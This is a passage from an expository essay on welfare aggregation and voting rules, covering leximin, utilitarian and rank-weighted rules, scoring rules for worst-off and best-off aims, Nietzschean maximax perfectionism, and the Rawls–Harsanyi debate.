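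The same procedure shows that any two vectors with equal sums tie. If the sums differ, as with Q's 17 and P's 12, we subtract 5/3 from each of Q's utilities. The resulting vector sums to 12, so it ties with P. Q beats this vector by weak Pareto, so Q also beats P.

Leximin and the utilitarian rule both satisfy anonymity, strong Pareto, separability and minimal equity. In these theorems they differ only in their invariance axioms, a conclusion d'Aspremont calls "disturbing". It seems to turn a moral disagreement into one about measurement. If an organiser can't tell how much anyone gains, the utilitarian rule is unavailable, and leximin's invariance axiom describes a real limit on what the organiser knows. But an organiser who knows that one agent would lose a million units so that another could gain 0.0001, and who ignores the difference, has made a moral decision. D'Aspremont and Gevers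 also doubted that leximin makes gathering information much easier. They thought that if we can compare people at all, it is natural to assume we can compare both their levels and their gains.

Allowing comparisons of both utility levels and utility differences weakens the invariance axiom, because only a common zero and a common unit remain arbitrary. Together with anonymity, strong Pareto and separability, the weaker axiom allows only leximin, leximax and rules that follow the sum of utilities whenever the sums differ, provided there are at least three agents. Adding minimal equity rules out leximax. Adding continuity rules out both leximax and leximin and makes equal sums tie, which leaves only the utilitarian rule. Allowing both comparisons is therefore not enough to produce a compromise between the sum and the extremes, which requires giving up separability or using still more information.

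In *A Story of Consistency*, Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos (2023) trace the difference between the utilitarian and worst-off rules to attitudes to uncertainty. In their setting, two colleagues must choose between a laboratory and a café before they know the weather. Suppose the laboratory gives them utilities of (1, 1) in any weather, and the café gives (0, 10) in sun and (10, 0) in rain. The worst-off rule selects the laboratory when the weather is known, whether sun or rain. But if sun and rain are equally likely, the café's expected utilities are (5, 5), so the rule selects the café. The utilitarian rule selects the café in all three cases.

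Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos derive the utilitarian rule from a condition that forbids this switch. To derive the worst-off rule, they replace each agent's expected utility with the lower of its two possible utilities. The café then offers (0, 0), so the worst-off rule stays with the laboratory and the utilitarian rule switches. This worst-case condition gives the worst-off rule little independent support, because accepting it already means judging the weather by its worst outcome, much as the rule judges a group by its worst-off member. One of their shared axioms, unanimity, is also slightly too strong as stated. It requires a group to reject (1, 3) if (1, 5) is available, but the worst-off rule ranks the two equally.

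### Transfers from better-off to worse-off

The Pigou–Dalton principle is a weaker equity axiom than Hammond equity. Under this principle, if a better-off agent gives some utility to a worse-off one, no utility is lost, and their order doesn't reverse, the result is at least as good as before. Hammond equity drops the condition that no utility is lost.

Suppose A transfers one unit to C under S, which changes (7, 6, 3) into (6, 6, 4).

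| Rule | Before | After | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-off (lowest utility) | 3 | 4 | Better |
| Utilitarian (sum) | 16 | 16 | Equal |
| Best-off (highest utility) | 7 | 6 | Worse |
| Worst-loss (largest loss) | 3 | 4 | Worse |

The worst-off rule satisfies the principle because such a transfer can't reduce the lowest utility. Leximin counts the transfer as an improvement unless the two agents swap places. The utilitarian rule satisfies the principle only because "at least as good" allows a tie. The best-off rule and leximax violate it, as does the rule for every other rank above the lowest. For example, a transfer from the middle-ranked agent to the lowest-ranked one can lower the middle utility.

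The worst-loss rule fails for a different reason. A is better off than C but has already lost 3, while C has lost only 1. A transfer from A to C therefore makes their welfare more equal but their losses less equal. Someone who thinks losses are the right measure will reject the principle as stated and apply it to losses instead.

Pigou–Dalton, combined with anonymity and strong Pareto, rules out P, the best-off rule's choice, without giving extreme priority to the worst-off. If A gives B one unit under P, the utilities change from (10, 1, 1) to (9, 2, 1), which Pigou–Dalton counts as an improvement. Q's utilities in descending order are (9, 5, 3), which are at least as high in every position and higher in two. By anonymity and strong Pareto, Q is therefore better than (9, 2, 1), and so better than P. Pigou–Dalton doesn't settle the choice among Q, R and S, so utilitarians and egalitarians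 can still disagree about those.

### From the lowest utility to the highest

The power means from the first section, (average of u_i^t)^(1/t), connect the three rules. At t = 0 we use the limit of this formula, which ranks actions by the product of the utilities. Moulin explains in *Cardinal Welfarism* which axioms produce this family. If there are at least three agents, a ranking that is continuous and separable, treats agents alike and respects strong Pareto can be written as a sum of g(u_i) for some increasing function g. If multiplying everyone's utility by the same positive number must also leave the ranking unchanged, g has to be a power or a logarithm. Pigou–Dalton then requires t ≤ 1.

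In the table, the choice passes through all four actions as t rises.

| Power t | Action with the highest score |
|---|---|
| Below about −3.29 | R |
| From −3.29 to −0.87 | S |
| From −0.87 to 2.45 | Q |
| Above 2.45 | P |

Q has the highest product (135, against 126 for S) and the highest sum. It also ranks first at t = 2, because its squares add up to 115 and P's to 102. At t = 2 the rule ranks (10, 0) above (5, 5), which violates Pigou–Dalton, so a rule can violate that principle and still make the utilitarian choice in a particular case.

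At the two ends of the scale, the rankings approach leximin and leximax rather than the plain minimum and maximum rules. Q and S both have a minimum of 3, but S scores higher for every t below −0.87 because a power mean always gives some weight to the other agents.

Except at t = 1, these scores depend on where zero is. At t = −2 the group chooses S, but if we add 10 to every utility, it chooses Q, although nobody's position relative to anyone else has changed. Power means therefore suit quantities with a natural zero, such as years of life, better than utilities with an arbitrary one. Blackorby and Bossert describe another family, named after Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak, whose choices stay the same when we add the same amount to everyone's utility. It scores an action by −Σ e^(−γu_i), and approaches the utilitarian rule as γ falls to zero and the worst-off rule as γ grows. But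 its choices depend on the unit of utility. With γ = 0.5 it chooses S, and if we triple all the utilities it chooses R.

Rank-weighted sums need neither a natural zero nor a natural unit. They sort the utilities from lowest to highest and give each rank a fixed weight:

λ_1·u_(1) + λ_2·u_(2) + … + λ_n·u_(n)

In the table, weights of (1, 0, 0) select R, (5, 3, 1) select S, (1, 1, 1) select Q and (0, 0, 1) select P. Pigou–Dalton holds if the weights never increase from the worst-off to the best-off. The earlier mixture of average and lowest utility belongs to this family because it gives everyone equal weight and adds extra weight for the worst-off. In the table, it selects R when the average's share is below 3/8 and Q when it is above, but never S.

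Rank-weighted sums violate separability unless all the weights are equal. With weights of (5, 3, 1), S beats Q by 40 to 39. If C had 100 under both actions instead of 3, Q would beat S by 152 to 151, although the choice would still not affect C. Whether this is a defect depends on why we care about the worse-off. Barrett notes that some philosophers use separability to distinguish two views. On one, a person's low welfare matters in itself, so C's welfare should make no difference to a choice that affects only A and B. On the other, inequality matters, so C's welfare may be relevant, because raising it from 3 to 100 changes how A and B compare with the rest of the group.

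## Which voting rule serves each aim when only rankings are known

All the rules so far, including rank-weighted sums, use the agents' utilities, but a ballot usually gives only a ranking. An agent who ranks X above Y above Z might have utilities of (10, 9, 0) or (10, 1, 0), and the ballot doesn't show which. The organiser therefore can't identify the best-off or worst-off agent under any option, and can only estimate how well off that agent is likely to be.

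Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2011), in *On the Justice of Decision Rules*, work out which voting rule makes the best use of such estimates. They assume that there are at least three options, that utilities are comparable between agents, and that each agent's utility for each option is a separate random draw from one distribution, which runs from 0 to a ceiling ū. Given the ballots, they score each option by the expected value of the lowest, highest or average utility it gives the agents, depending on the aim. The best rule for an aim always elects an option with the highest score.

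### From positions to points

Under these assumptions, a ballot shows only the rank of an agent's utility for each option. If the agent ranks an option t-th from the bottom among k options, the agent's utility for it is the t-th lowest of k draws. Let m_t be the expected value of that draw. With three options and utilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, m_t is 1/4 for last place, 1/2 for the middle and 3/4 for first.

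A scoring rule gives an option a fixed number of points for each position on a ballot and elects the option with the most points. We can set last place to 0 and first place to 1, so with three options only the middle weight remains to be chosen. Three values have names:

- Plurality voting (0) counts only first places.
- The Borda rule (1/2) makes the steps between positions equal.
- Negative voting (1) elects the option with the fewest last places.

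For the utilitarian aim, the best rule is exactly a scoring rule. The expected sum of utilities is the sum of the expected utilities, so the points can be the expected utilities themselves, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

w_t = (m_t − m_1)/(m_k − m_1)

For the other two aims, Apesteguia and colleagues multiply these weights by a correction:

- Worst-off aim: w_t × m_k/m_t
- Best-off aim: w_t × (ū − m_k)/(ū − m_t)

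With three options and uniform utilities, the utilitarian weight for the middle-ranked option is (1/2 − 1/4)/(3/4 − 1/4) = 0.5, which gives the Borda rule. The middle-ranked option's weight is 0.5 × (3/4)/(1/2) = 0.75 under the worst-off aim and 0.5 × (1/4)/(1/2) = 0.25 under the best-off aim.

The corrections come from an approximation. The expected minimum of several independent random quantities has no simple formula in general, but if each follows an exponential distribution, it is 1 divided by the sum of the reciprocals of their means. The expected minimum is therefore largest when that sum is smallest. In the uniform case, a last place adds 4 to the sum, a middle place 2 and a first place 4/3. Moving an option from last to middle on one ballot reduces the sum by 2, which is three quarters of the 8/3 reduction from moving it to first.

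For the best-off aim, the same reasoning applies to each agent's shortfall from the ceiling, because the best-off agent has the smallest shortfall. The reciprocals are 4/3 for last place, 2 for the middle and 4 for first, and we want their sum to be large. Moving an option from last to middle adds only a quarter as much as moving it from last to first.

The voting rule for the worst-off aim tends towards negative voting, because the agent with the lowest utility from an option probably ranked it last. The rule for the best-off aim tends towards plurality, because the agent with the highest utility from an option probably ranked it first. With nine options and uniform utilities, the worst-off weights exceed 0.5 for every position but the last, and the best-off weights are below 0.5 for every position but the first.

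### Seven ballots and a compromise

Suppose four agents rank X first, Y second and Z third, while three rank Z first, Y second and X third. X gets 4 points and Z gets 3 whatever the middle weight is, while Y gets 7 times that weight. The table also gives the exact expected values for uniform utilities, without the exponential approximation.

| Option | Points, best-off weight | Points, utilitarian weight | Points, worst-off weight | Expected highest utility | Expected average | Expected lowest utility |
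|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Y | 1.75 | 3.5 | 5.25 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Z | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.08 |

X wins under the best-off and utilitarian weights, and Y wins under the worst-off weights. Nobody ranks Y first or last. The exact values give the same winners.

Y wins whenever the middle weight is above 4/7, and a utilitarian can have reason to set it that high. If agents tend to like most options, their higher utilities are close together and the larger differences are near the bottom. Apesteguia and colleagues prove that the utilitarian weights then lean towards negative voting, and towards plurality if low utilities are more common. If the probability density of utility rises linearly from zero, the utilitarian middle weight is exactly 4/7 and X and Y tie. If it rises with the square of utility, the weight is 0.6 and Y wins by 4.2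 to 4. An organiser who sees a group choose Y therefore can't infer that the group cares specially about the worst-off.

### Where the approximation fails

Apesteguia and colleagues call their two corrected rules approximately optimal, meaning that they would be optimal if the utilities at each position were exponentially distributed with the same means. This doesn't guarantee that the rules usually elect the right option. They also derive the exact rules, which need not be scoring rules, and comparing these with the corrected rules shows that the approximation can be poor.

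Suppose four of five agents rank X, Y, Z and the fifth ranks Z, Y, X. X beats Y by 4 to 3.75 under the worst-off weights, but Y has the higher expected lowest utility, at 0.239 against 0.227. The discrepancy grows with the size of the group. If 100 agents hold these two rankings, Y has the higher expected lowest utility once at least six of them rank X last (0.052 against 0.050 at six), but with a middle weight of 0.75, Y wins only if more than 25 do.

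The best-off weights have the opposite fault. If five agents rank X, Y, Z and four rank Y, Z, X, a middle weight of 0.25 elects Y by 5.25 to 5. But X has the higher expected maximum utility, 0.938 against 0.931, because five first places are more likely than four to include a very high utility.

In both cases the corrections don't go far enough towards the extreme rules. This agrees with an earlier study of three options by the same economists. In *On the Justice of Voting Systems*, Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2006) compared scoring rules by how often they elect the option that is actually best for each aim. For the best-off aim, they proved that plurality is among the best scoring rules in a group of any size. For the worst-off aim, they simulated nearly four million sets of utilities and found that the best middle weight approaches 1, the weight used in negative voting, as the group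 grows, but never reaches it.

In the same simulations, even the best scoring rules sometimes missed the right option because the ballots lack information. For the utilitarian aim, the best rule found the right option about 75% of the time at every group size tested, up to 100 agents. For the worst-off aim, the best rule's success rate fell considerably as the group grew.

The worst-off correction also depends on where the utility scale starts. If utilities are uniform between 10 and 11 instead of between 0 and 1, the expected lowest utility of every option rises by 10, so the best option doesn't change. But the corrected middle weight drops from 0.75 to 0.5 × 10.75/10.5, or about 0.51, and the seven agents elect X instead of Y. The value 0.75 is therefore useful mainly as an indication of the direction of the correction.

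### Unequal stakes and shared interests

The assumption that all utilities come from one distribution matters most for the best-off aim. Suppose that one of the three agents who rank Z first has utilities between 0 and 10, while the other six agents have utilities between 0 and 1. That agent expects 7.5 from Z, 5 from Y and 2.5 from X, so Z now serves the best-off aim better than X, although X has more first places. If the organiser knows that one agent has far more at stake, the group should choose that agent's favourite instead of counting first places, just as the best-off rule does when utilities are known.

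Independence between agents matters because extreme values are more likely with more independent draws. If the four supporters of X have identical utilities, and so do the three supporters of Z, the seven agents count as only two when finding a maximum or a minimum. X and Z then have the same expected maximum, about 0.76, and the best-off aim no longer favours the larger bloc. The worst-off aim still selects Y. The utilitarian aim still selects X because four agents with identical utilities count four times in a sum.

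Even without these complications, calculating the weights requires knowing the distribution. Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues (2023), in *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation*, offer a scoring rule for the utilitarian aim that doesn't require this knowledge. With m options, the option in kth place from the top gets as many points as there are ways to choose k or more items from m. For any distribution of utilities between 0 and 1 with median ν, the winner's expected total utility is at least ν/2 times the highest that any ranking-based rule could achieve. With three options the points are 7, 4 and 1, which are equally spaced, so this is the Borda rule again. The guarantee is modest, only a quarter of that maximum for uniform utilities, and it doesn't extend to the highest or lowest utility.

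### Honest ballots

Apesteguia and colleagues assume that agents report their true rankings. Kim's *Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules* (2013) shows that this is reasonable when no option is more popular than another in advance and each agent knows only its own preferences. An agent then has no reason to expect the other ballots to favour any particular option, so giving an option more points makes it more likely to win. Ranking truthfully is therefore best as long as the others do so too.

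Kim applies this result to the 2011 rules, reasoning that they are all Pareto efficient before agents learn their preferences. This is true for the ex ante version of the worst-off aim but not for the ex post version, which the 2011 paper uses. With seven agents and uniform utilities, all agents have the same prospects as one another under each of the three scoring rules, and the Borda rule gives the highest expected average utility. Every agent would therefore choose the Borda rule in advance over the rules with weights of 0.25 or 0.75. The conclusion about honesty still holds because it requires only symmetry between the options.

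Agents who have seen an opinion poll can use it to vote strategically. Under the Borda rule, if two of the three agents who prefer Z rank Y first instead, Y gets 4.5 points and beats X, their least preferred option. Under the worst-off weights, X's supporters might try to defeat Y by ranking it last. Two of them must do this to bring Y below X's 4 points, but their ballots also raise Z to 4.5, so Z, their least preferred option, wins.

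Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fernandez (2022), in *Regret-Free Truth-Telling Voting Rules*, study voters who learn only which option won. Their condition, regret-free truth-telling, is weaker than strategy-proofness because it allows a lie that would have helped the voter if the same lie would have hurt the voter under some other set of ballots consistent with the same winner. A voter who wants to avoid regret can then safely tell the truth. With three options, negative voting satisfies the condition if ties are broken by a fixed order of the options or by one agent's ranking. No scoring rule with a middle weight below 1 satisfies it, so plurality, the Borda rule and the rules with middle weights of 0.25 and 0.75 all fail.

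### Using positions directly

Arribillaga and colleagues also examine a worst-off rule that uses only rankings. It elects the option whose worst position on any ballot is highest. In the seven-agent election, this is Y, whose worst position is second. If all agents' utilities come from the same distribution, the rule is equivalent to comparing the lowest expected utility any agent gets from each option, which is 1/4 for X and Z and 1/2 for Y.

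The position-based rule gives a single ballot much more power than the expected-minimum criterion does. If eight agents rank X, Y, Z and one ranks Z, Y, X, the rule elects Y. But the expected lowest utility is higher under X, at 0.21 against 0.18, because the lowest of nine middling utilities is likely to be below one agent's utility from its last choice. In a large electorate, every option will probably be somebody's last choice, and in that case the rule can't distinguish between them.

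Positions can also measure inequality. In *A Comparison of Social Welfare Functions Using the Gini Coefficient*, Darmann, Eckert and Klamler (2024) treat an agent's satisfaction as the number of Borda points it gives the winner, and compare how unequal satisfaction is under the Borda and plurality rules. In *Borda vs. Plurality Rule*, a summary of the version published in 2025, Klamler reports that the Borda rule leads to more equal satisfaction with three options, but that the plurality winner sometimes produces less inequality with four or more.

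These findings concern equality, which is a different aim from protecting the worst-off, since agents are perfectly equal even if they all rank the winner second from last. The Borda rule does not ensure much equality, even with three options. In the seven-agent election, both rules elect X, which gives four agents full satisfaction and three none. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 under perfect equality, is 3/7 for X and 0 for Y.

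In *Interpreting the Will of the People*, Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021) asked participants to distribute tasks or a political donation on behalf of five people whose rankings they could see. More than 60% followed rules that put more weight on avoiding low-ranked options than on granting high-ranked ones, and few sided consistently with the majority.

Ambuehl, Blesse and colleagues (2023), in *Politicians’ Social Welfare Criteria*, put similar choices to 423 German legislators. One case was the five-agent election described above, in which Y wins only if the middle weight is at least 0.8. The legislators, too, thought it more important on average to spare people their last choice than to give them their first.

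A middle weight above 0.5 could reflect a belief that people care most about avoiding their last choice. Ambuehl and colleagues therefore asked the legislators how much they thought the citizens would pay for or against each outcome. Choosing the outcome with the highest total would have favoured the majority's first choice far more often than the legislators did. Their decisions better fitted a formula that gives extra utility less weight when a person already has more, so beliefs about the strength of preferences can't fully explain their support for compromise.

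## The moral case for the best-off and for the worst-off

The German legislators leaned towards people at risk of getting their last choice, while Friedrich Nietzsche leaned towards exceptional individuals. In the sixth section of "Schopenhauer as Educator" (1874), he takes up the proposition that "Mankind must toil unceasingly to bring forth individual great men", and adds that mankind has no other task. He argues that to give our lives the highest value, we should live for "the good of the rarest and most valuable types" and not for the majority.

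Nietzsche's argument starts from biology. When one species passes into a higher one, he says, the goal lies in a few exceptional specimens that appear here and there in favourable conditions, not in the general level of the mass. Because human beings can know their goal, they have a duty to create the conditions in which such specimens appear. He expects people to find it unreasonable that one person should exist for the sake of another, even though they will readily die for the state. He replies that letting a majority decide a question of value is no more reasonable.

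The biological step is weak. Even if new species begin with a few unusual individuals, nothing follows about what anyone should aim at. The reply about majorities is better, because an appeal to numbers depends on the assumption that each person's good counts equally. But Nietzsche gives little argument for denying that assumption.

Nietzsche's great people are philosophers, artists and saints, and none of them is great because of being well off. He writes that in the saint the ego has melted away and suffering has become sympathy with all living things. A utility function that recorded how well each agent fares would probably fail to identify the saint as great. The great person also doesn't have to belong to the present group, since the essay asks its readers to prepare for someone who may come later.

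### A maximax principle about excellence

Thomas Hurka (2022), in *Nietzsche como um filósofo perfeccionista*, the Portuguese version of a 2007 essay, reads Nietzsche as a perfectionist, someone who holds that a good life consists of excellences such as knowledge or difficult achievement, whether or not anyone enjoys or wants them. On Hurka's reading, the value in a society depends on the excellence of its few most perfect members, not on the total or average across all members. He calls this "maximax" and contrasts it with Rawls's maximin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche’s Moral and Political Philosophy* quotes an earlier formulation by Hurka, in which everyone's overriding goal is "the greatest lifetime value of the single most perfect individual", or of the few most perfect if perfections are not fully comparable.

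Maximax is more radical than a preference for talent, because it can favour giving everything to one person even when all are equally gifted. Suppose ten such people share 100 units of training, and each person's excellence is the square root of the training they receive. Equal shares give each person an excellence of about 3.2, while giving all the training to one person gives that person 10 and the others zero. Maximax favours the second division, whoever gets the training, although total excellence falls from about 32 to 10. Hurka considers a version that, like leximax, would turn to the next-best people once nothing more could be done for the best. He rejects it as less faithful to Nietzsche, who seems to give the achievements of lesser people no value.

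This principle gives everyone the same goal but requires different conduct from different people. The best should mostly pursue their own perfection, while respecting their peers' perfection, and the rest should sacrifice themselves for the best. Hurka thinks this explains why Nietzsche praises egoism in some people and condemns it in others.

Finding a maximum also requires a scale of excellence, and Hurka sketches one. Nietzsche admired people who organise many different aims under a single dominant one. Suppose a goal is worth one point, plus one for every goal that someone achieves as a means to it. Seven unconnected goals are then worth 7, while six goals that all serve a seventh are worth 13. If four goals serve two others, two for each, and those two serve a final one, the total is 17. Hurka doesn't mean the numbers literally, but they show that comparing people's excellence is possible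 in principle. A purely formal measure also gives a high score to a well-organised life with a bad purpose. Hurka suggests that Nietzsche could lower the score of an activity that arises from resentment or aims to obstruct excellent people.

Other readers have tried to soften the maximax passages. Walter Kaufmann held that Nietzsche cared about the best people because he thought most other lives had no value to add. Hurka replies that *Beyond Good and Evil* accepts reducing people to "incomplete" human beings for the sake of an aristocracy, which makes sense only if they had some perfection to lose. James Conant proposed that great individuals matter as models anyone can follow, and that translating *Exemplar* as "specimen" hides this. But Nietzsche uses the same word for ordinary plants and animals earlier in the section, and he calls members of the majority, taken individually, the least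 valuable. Hurka's reading fits these passages better.

It is harder to show that Nietzsche intended a rule for groups. Rutherford (2018), in *Nietzsche as perfectionist*, argues that the texts support neither the objective standard of perfection nor the shared goal that Hurka finds in them. He reads Nietzsche as holding that a noble person projects an individual ideal of life, which cannot be shared, and judges other things by it. If so, the best-off rule has nothing to maximise, because no common scale ranks one noble life above another. Nietzsche's claim in the 1874 essay that culture can set "a single task before each of us" fits this reading poorly. But the essay is an early work, and a reader could accept Hurka's account of it without extending that account to everything Nietzsche wrote later.

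The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a middle position. It treats maximax as implicit in Nietzsche's attack on conventional morality, which he rejects because it holds back the highest people, apparently without regard to any harm its loss would do to everyone else. But it denies that he had a political philosophy or a theory of how to act. This seems the safest reading, and under it Nietzsche has little in common with an organiser who looks for the largest number in a table.

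If the best-off rule maximises excellence instead of welfare, following it also no longer amounts to obeying one agent, because the action that would make someone most excellent may be one she would never choose. Nietzsche thought that great achievements require great suffering, and he worried that gifted people who learn to value comfort will waste their gifts. A group that maximised the excellence of its most excellent member might therefore have to overrule that member.

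### Happiness at the top

In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, Hurka finds "no appeal whatever" in the idea that society should maximise the happiness of its happiest members. He finds the same idea about excellence at least intelligible. He explains the difference by arguing that happiness and excellence make different demands on us once we have a fair amount of them.

If you have had a good lunch and could get a free chocolate bar nearby, you do nothing wrong by staying where you are, even though you would enjoy it. Neither does a bystander who doesn't fetch it for you. Hurka concludes that nobody has a duty to raise a person's happiness beyond a reasonable level. But someone with Bach's talent could reach a respectable standard with very little effort, and his duty to develop the talent doesn't seem to end there. If anything, the duty seems stronger for him than for other people.

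If we are no longer morally required to increase happiness above some level, the happiest member of a group reaches that level first, so a best-off rule for happiness favors the gains that matter least. Excellence has no such level, but this shows only that gains at the top still count. A perfectionist could add up everybody's achievements, or try to raise those of the least accomplished, which Hurka accepts as an intelligible aim. Maximax also requires that lesser achievements have no weight compared with the greatest.

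That thought may be appealing partly because great music benefits everyone who hears it. The utilitarian rule already counts those benefits, but Hurka believes we can set them aside and still see a reason for Bach to develop his gift. We might test this by imagining that Bach must choose between writing one supreme work that nobody will ever hear and teaching a thousand children to sing well. Anyone who now prefers the teaching was probably counting the benefits to listeners in the original case.

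Rawls discusses Nietzsche's view as a form of perfectionism, not as the opposite of his own principle. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999, revised edition; first published 1971) distinguishes a strict perfectionism, which directs society solely towards the highest achievements in art, science and culture, from a moderate one, which weighs excellence against other considerations. Rawls illustrates the strict version with the passage from "Schopenhauer as Educator". He objects that people disagree about what is excellent, so nobody who might turn out to have an unfashionable faith or way of life would agree to a principle that could sacrifice their liberty to somebody else's idea of perfection. People would remain free to support the arts through voluntary associations.

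This shows at most that people would not accept being bound by such a principle if they had to agree on terms without knowing which ideals they would hold. It doesn't show that Nietzsche was wrong about value. The argument's force depends on whether that kind of agreement is the right test.

### What the difference principle covers

Rawls's own theory has two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they are attached to positions everyone has a fair opportunity to attain, and only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. The last condition is the difference principle. The other requirements take priority over it, so a society may not restrict freedom of conscience to raise the wages of its poorest workers.

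The worst-off rule compares utilities, while the difference principle compares primary goods, which are things that people need whatever their aims. They include income and wealth, powers and opportunities, and the social conditions of self-respect. The principle also compares social positions instead of named individuals. Shenoy and Martin state it for a society divided into economic classes, each with a representative member. Its lexical version is leximin applied to these representatives.

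Finally, it applies to what Rawls calls the basic structure: the constitution, the property and tax systems, and similar institutions. In a note, Barrett's *Is Maximin egalitarian?* contrasts this with maximin as economists and philosophers use it, to rank particular outcomes. Rawls's principle does not cover a family choosing a holiday or a group choosing among P, Q, R and S.

Suppose one tax system gives unskilled workers a lifetime expectation of 30 units of primary goods, while another gives them 25 but gives everybody else more. The difference principle selects the first. Now suppose one unskilled worker is deeply unhappy for reasons unrelated to taxes, and would be slightly less unhappy under the second system. That worker's utility could decide the choice under the worst-off rule, but it has no effect under the difference principle, so a person who can barely be helped no longer determines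 the outcome for everyone else.

This protection has a drawback. Amartya Sen objected that an index of primary goods overlooks how different the circumstances of two people with the same income can be if one of them has a severe disability. A measure of utility would reflect this difference. Rawls postponed such cases by first working out principles for people who can all take part in social cooperation over a full life.

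### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

Rawls's best-known argument for his principles is a thought experiment in which people meet to settle the "foundation charter of their society", as *A Theory of Justice* puts it, from behind a veil of ignorance. They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, talents, religion or plans, or even how willing they are to take risks. Rawls argues that whatever they agree on is fair because nobody can tailor the principles to their own position.

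They would then have reason to look at the worst position each set of principles allows. Rawls introduces the maximin rule for choices under uncertainty with a table of gains and losses in hundreds of dollars. The first two columns below are his, and the others show how different decision rules score his three options.

| Option | Gain in three possible circumstances | Lowest | Average | Largest regret | Highest |
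|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −7, 8, 12 | −7 | 4.3 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | −8, 7, 14 | −8 | 4.3 | 13 | 14 |
| Third | 5, 6, 8 | 5 | 6.3 | 6 | 8 |

Maximin selects the third option, but this is an easy case. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four criteria for choosing when the probabilities are unknown: treating all circumstances as equally likely, maximin, minimax regret, and the Hurwicz criterion, which takes a weighted average of the best and worst results. The first three select the third option, and so does the Hurwicz criterion unless the best result gets more than about 68% of the weight.

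If we raise the second option's best result from 14 to 24, the criteria favor different options. The second option then has the highest average, at 7.7, and the first has the smallest regret, at 12. Only maximin still selects the third option without qualification. Anyone defending maximin has to explain why we should ignore the extra 10.

Rawls agrees that maximin is usually a poor guide to choice under uncertainty. He thinks it becomes reasonable when the chooser has good reason to distrust any estimate of the probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and faces alternatives that could lead to results she could hardly accept, such as slavery or religious persecution. He thinks the choice of principles for a society meets all three conditions because the choosers make it only once, it affects their descendants, and it puts their basic liberties at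 stake.

The third condition matters most to the argument. A guarantee of equal liberties looks attractive compared with a principle that might permit slavery, and a person need not be unusually cautious to insist on it. The conditions give much weaker support to the difference principle itself. Once everyone's liberties are secure and nobody is destitute, it is no longer obvious that people would care little about further gains, or that the remaining risks are intolerable.

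### Harsanyi's objection

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), John Harsanyi says that maximin leads to absurd decisions and that Rawls should not have based his theory on it. In one of his examples, a woman in New York can keep a tedious, badly paid job or take an excellent one in Chicago, but she would have to fly there, and there is a tiny chance that the plane will crash. The worst result of going is death, so under maximin she should stay.

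Suppose she values death at 0, the job in New York at 30 and the job in Chicago at 100. If the chance of a crash is one in a million, flying to Chicago has an expected utility of 99.9999. Under maximin, she would stay in New York even if the chance were one in a trillion, because the rule takes no account of how likely the worst result is.

Harsanyi had already proposed another way to choose impartially, before Rawls's first paper on the subject. Imagine that you are about to become one of the n members of a society, with an equal chance of becoming each, and that you will have that person's circumstances and preferences. A rational chooser maximises expected utility, which is

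(1/n) × (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_n)

This is average utility. When the number of people is fixed, it ranks societies as the utilitarian rule does.

Average utility differs from average income. If the utility of an income is its square root, a society in which two people have incomes of 16 each has the same average utility, 4, as one in which they have 4 and 36, although the second society has the higher average income. The utilities already reflect the chooser's caution, so on Harsanyi's view, someone who also gave extra weight to the lowest utility would be counting that caution twice.

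Rawls could reply that the flight example meets only one of his conditions for using maximin, that one result is terrible. The traveller knows the odds and cares a great deal about the better job. The example therefore refutes maximin as a general rule, but Rawls never defended it as one. He also did not intend the difference principle for individual decisions like hers. Harsanyi found this restriction implausible because he saw no reason why the basic principles of morality should change with the scale of the problem.

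Rawls argued that people behind the veil have no evidence that they are equally likely to occupy each position. But Harsanyi doesn't need such evidence, because whoever designs the thought experiment can stipulate equal chances as a way to give everyone's interests equal weight. Refusing to let the parties use probabilities is also a stipulation, and it needs its own defence.

A stronger reply is that when the chooser imagines becoming each person with that person's aims, she is adding up satisfactions that different people have by different standards, rather than working out the prospects of one person with a settled view of what is good. Rawls concluded that her "expected utility" is not an expectation in the ordinary sense. Imagining oneself in another person's place also does not automatically put both people's utilities on a common scale.

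Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, also separated his principle from the decision rule. He called them "two very different things" and promised reasons for the principle that would be "completely independent" of the rule. One reason concerns the strains of commitment. People should not agree to terms they might be unable to honour if they turned out to be the losers. Another concerns reciprocity. If citizens start from a presumption of equality, those who end up with more can justify their advantage to those with less by showing that it benefits everyone.

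The example of the flight does not undermine these reasons. They count heavily against a society that sacrifices a few people's liberties to raise the average, but less against one that protects liberties, guarantees a decent minimum and then maximises the average, because the losers there can honour their commitments without heroism. Rawls later treated this mixed view as a separate rival and relied on reciprocity, not maximin, to answer it. He also suspected that people who try to set the right minimum end up using something like the difference principle, but they do so only if they set the minimum as high as possible.

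### A derivation without a veil

Bertil Tungodden and Peter Vallentyne (2005) tried to derive the worst-off rule from concerns for efficiency and equality, without relying on choice under uncertainty. Efficiency, meaning strong Pareto combined with anonymity, comes first. When it doesn't rank two distributions, the more equal one is more just. With a few further conditions on equality, they proved that the distribution whose worst-off member is better off is always more just.

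Barrett's *Is Maximin egalitarian?* uses cases such as (9, 15, 15) versus (14, 14, 50) to argue against the conditions on equality. Efficiency doesn't rank these two, because the first has the higher middle number and the second has the higher lowest and highest numbers.

The distribution (9, 15, 15) is more equal than (14, 14, 50), whether equality depends on absolute gaps or on ratios. If it depends on absolute gaps, subtracting 13 from everyone in (14, 14, 50) gives an equally equal distribution, (1, 1, 37). Moving 14 units from the richest person to the second then gives (1, 15, 23), and moving 8 from the richest to the poorest gives (9, 15, 15). Both transfers increase equality. If equality depends on ratios, we can instead halve (14, 14, 50) to get (7, 7, 25), and two transfers again lead to (9, 15, 15).

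A concern for equality therefore favours the distribution whose poorest member has 9, while maximin favours the one whose poorest member has 14. Once we accept that any reasonable measure of equality conflicts with maximin in some cases, the premises of the derivation contradict one another.

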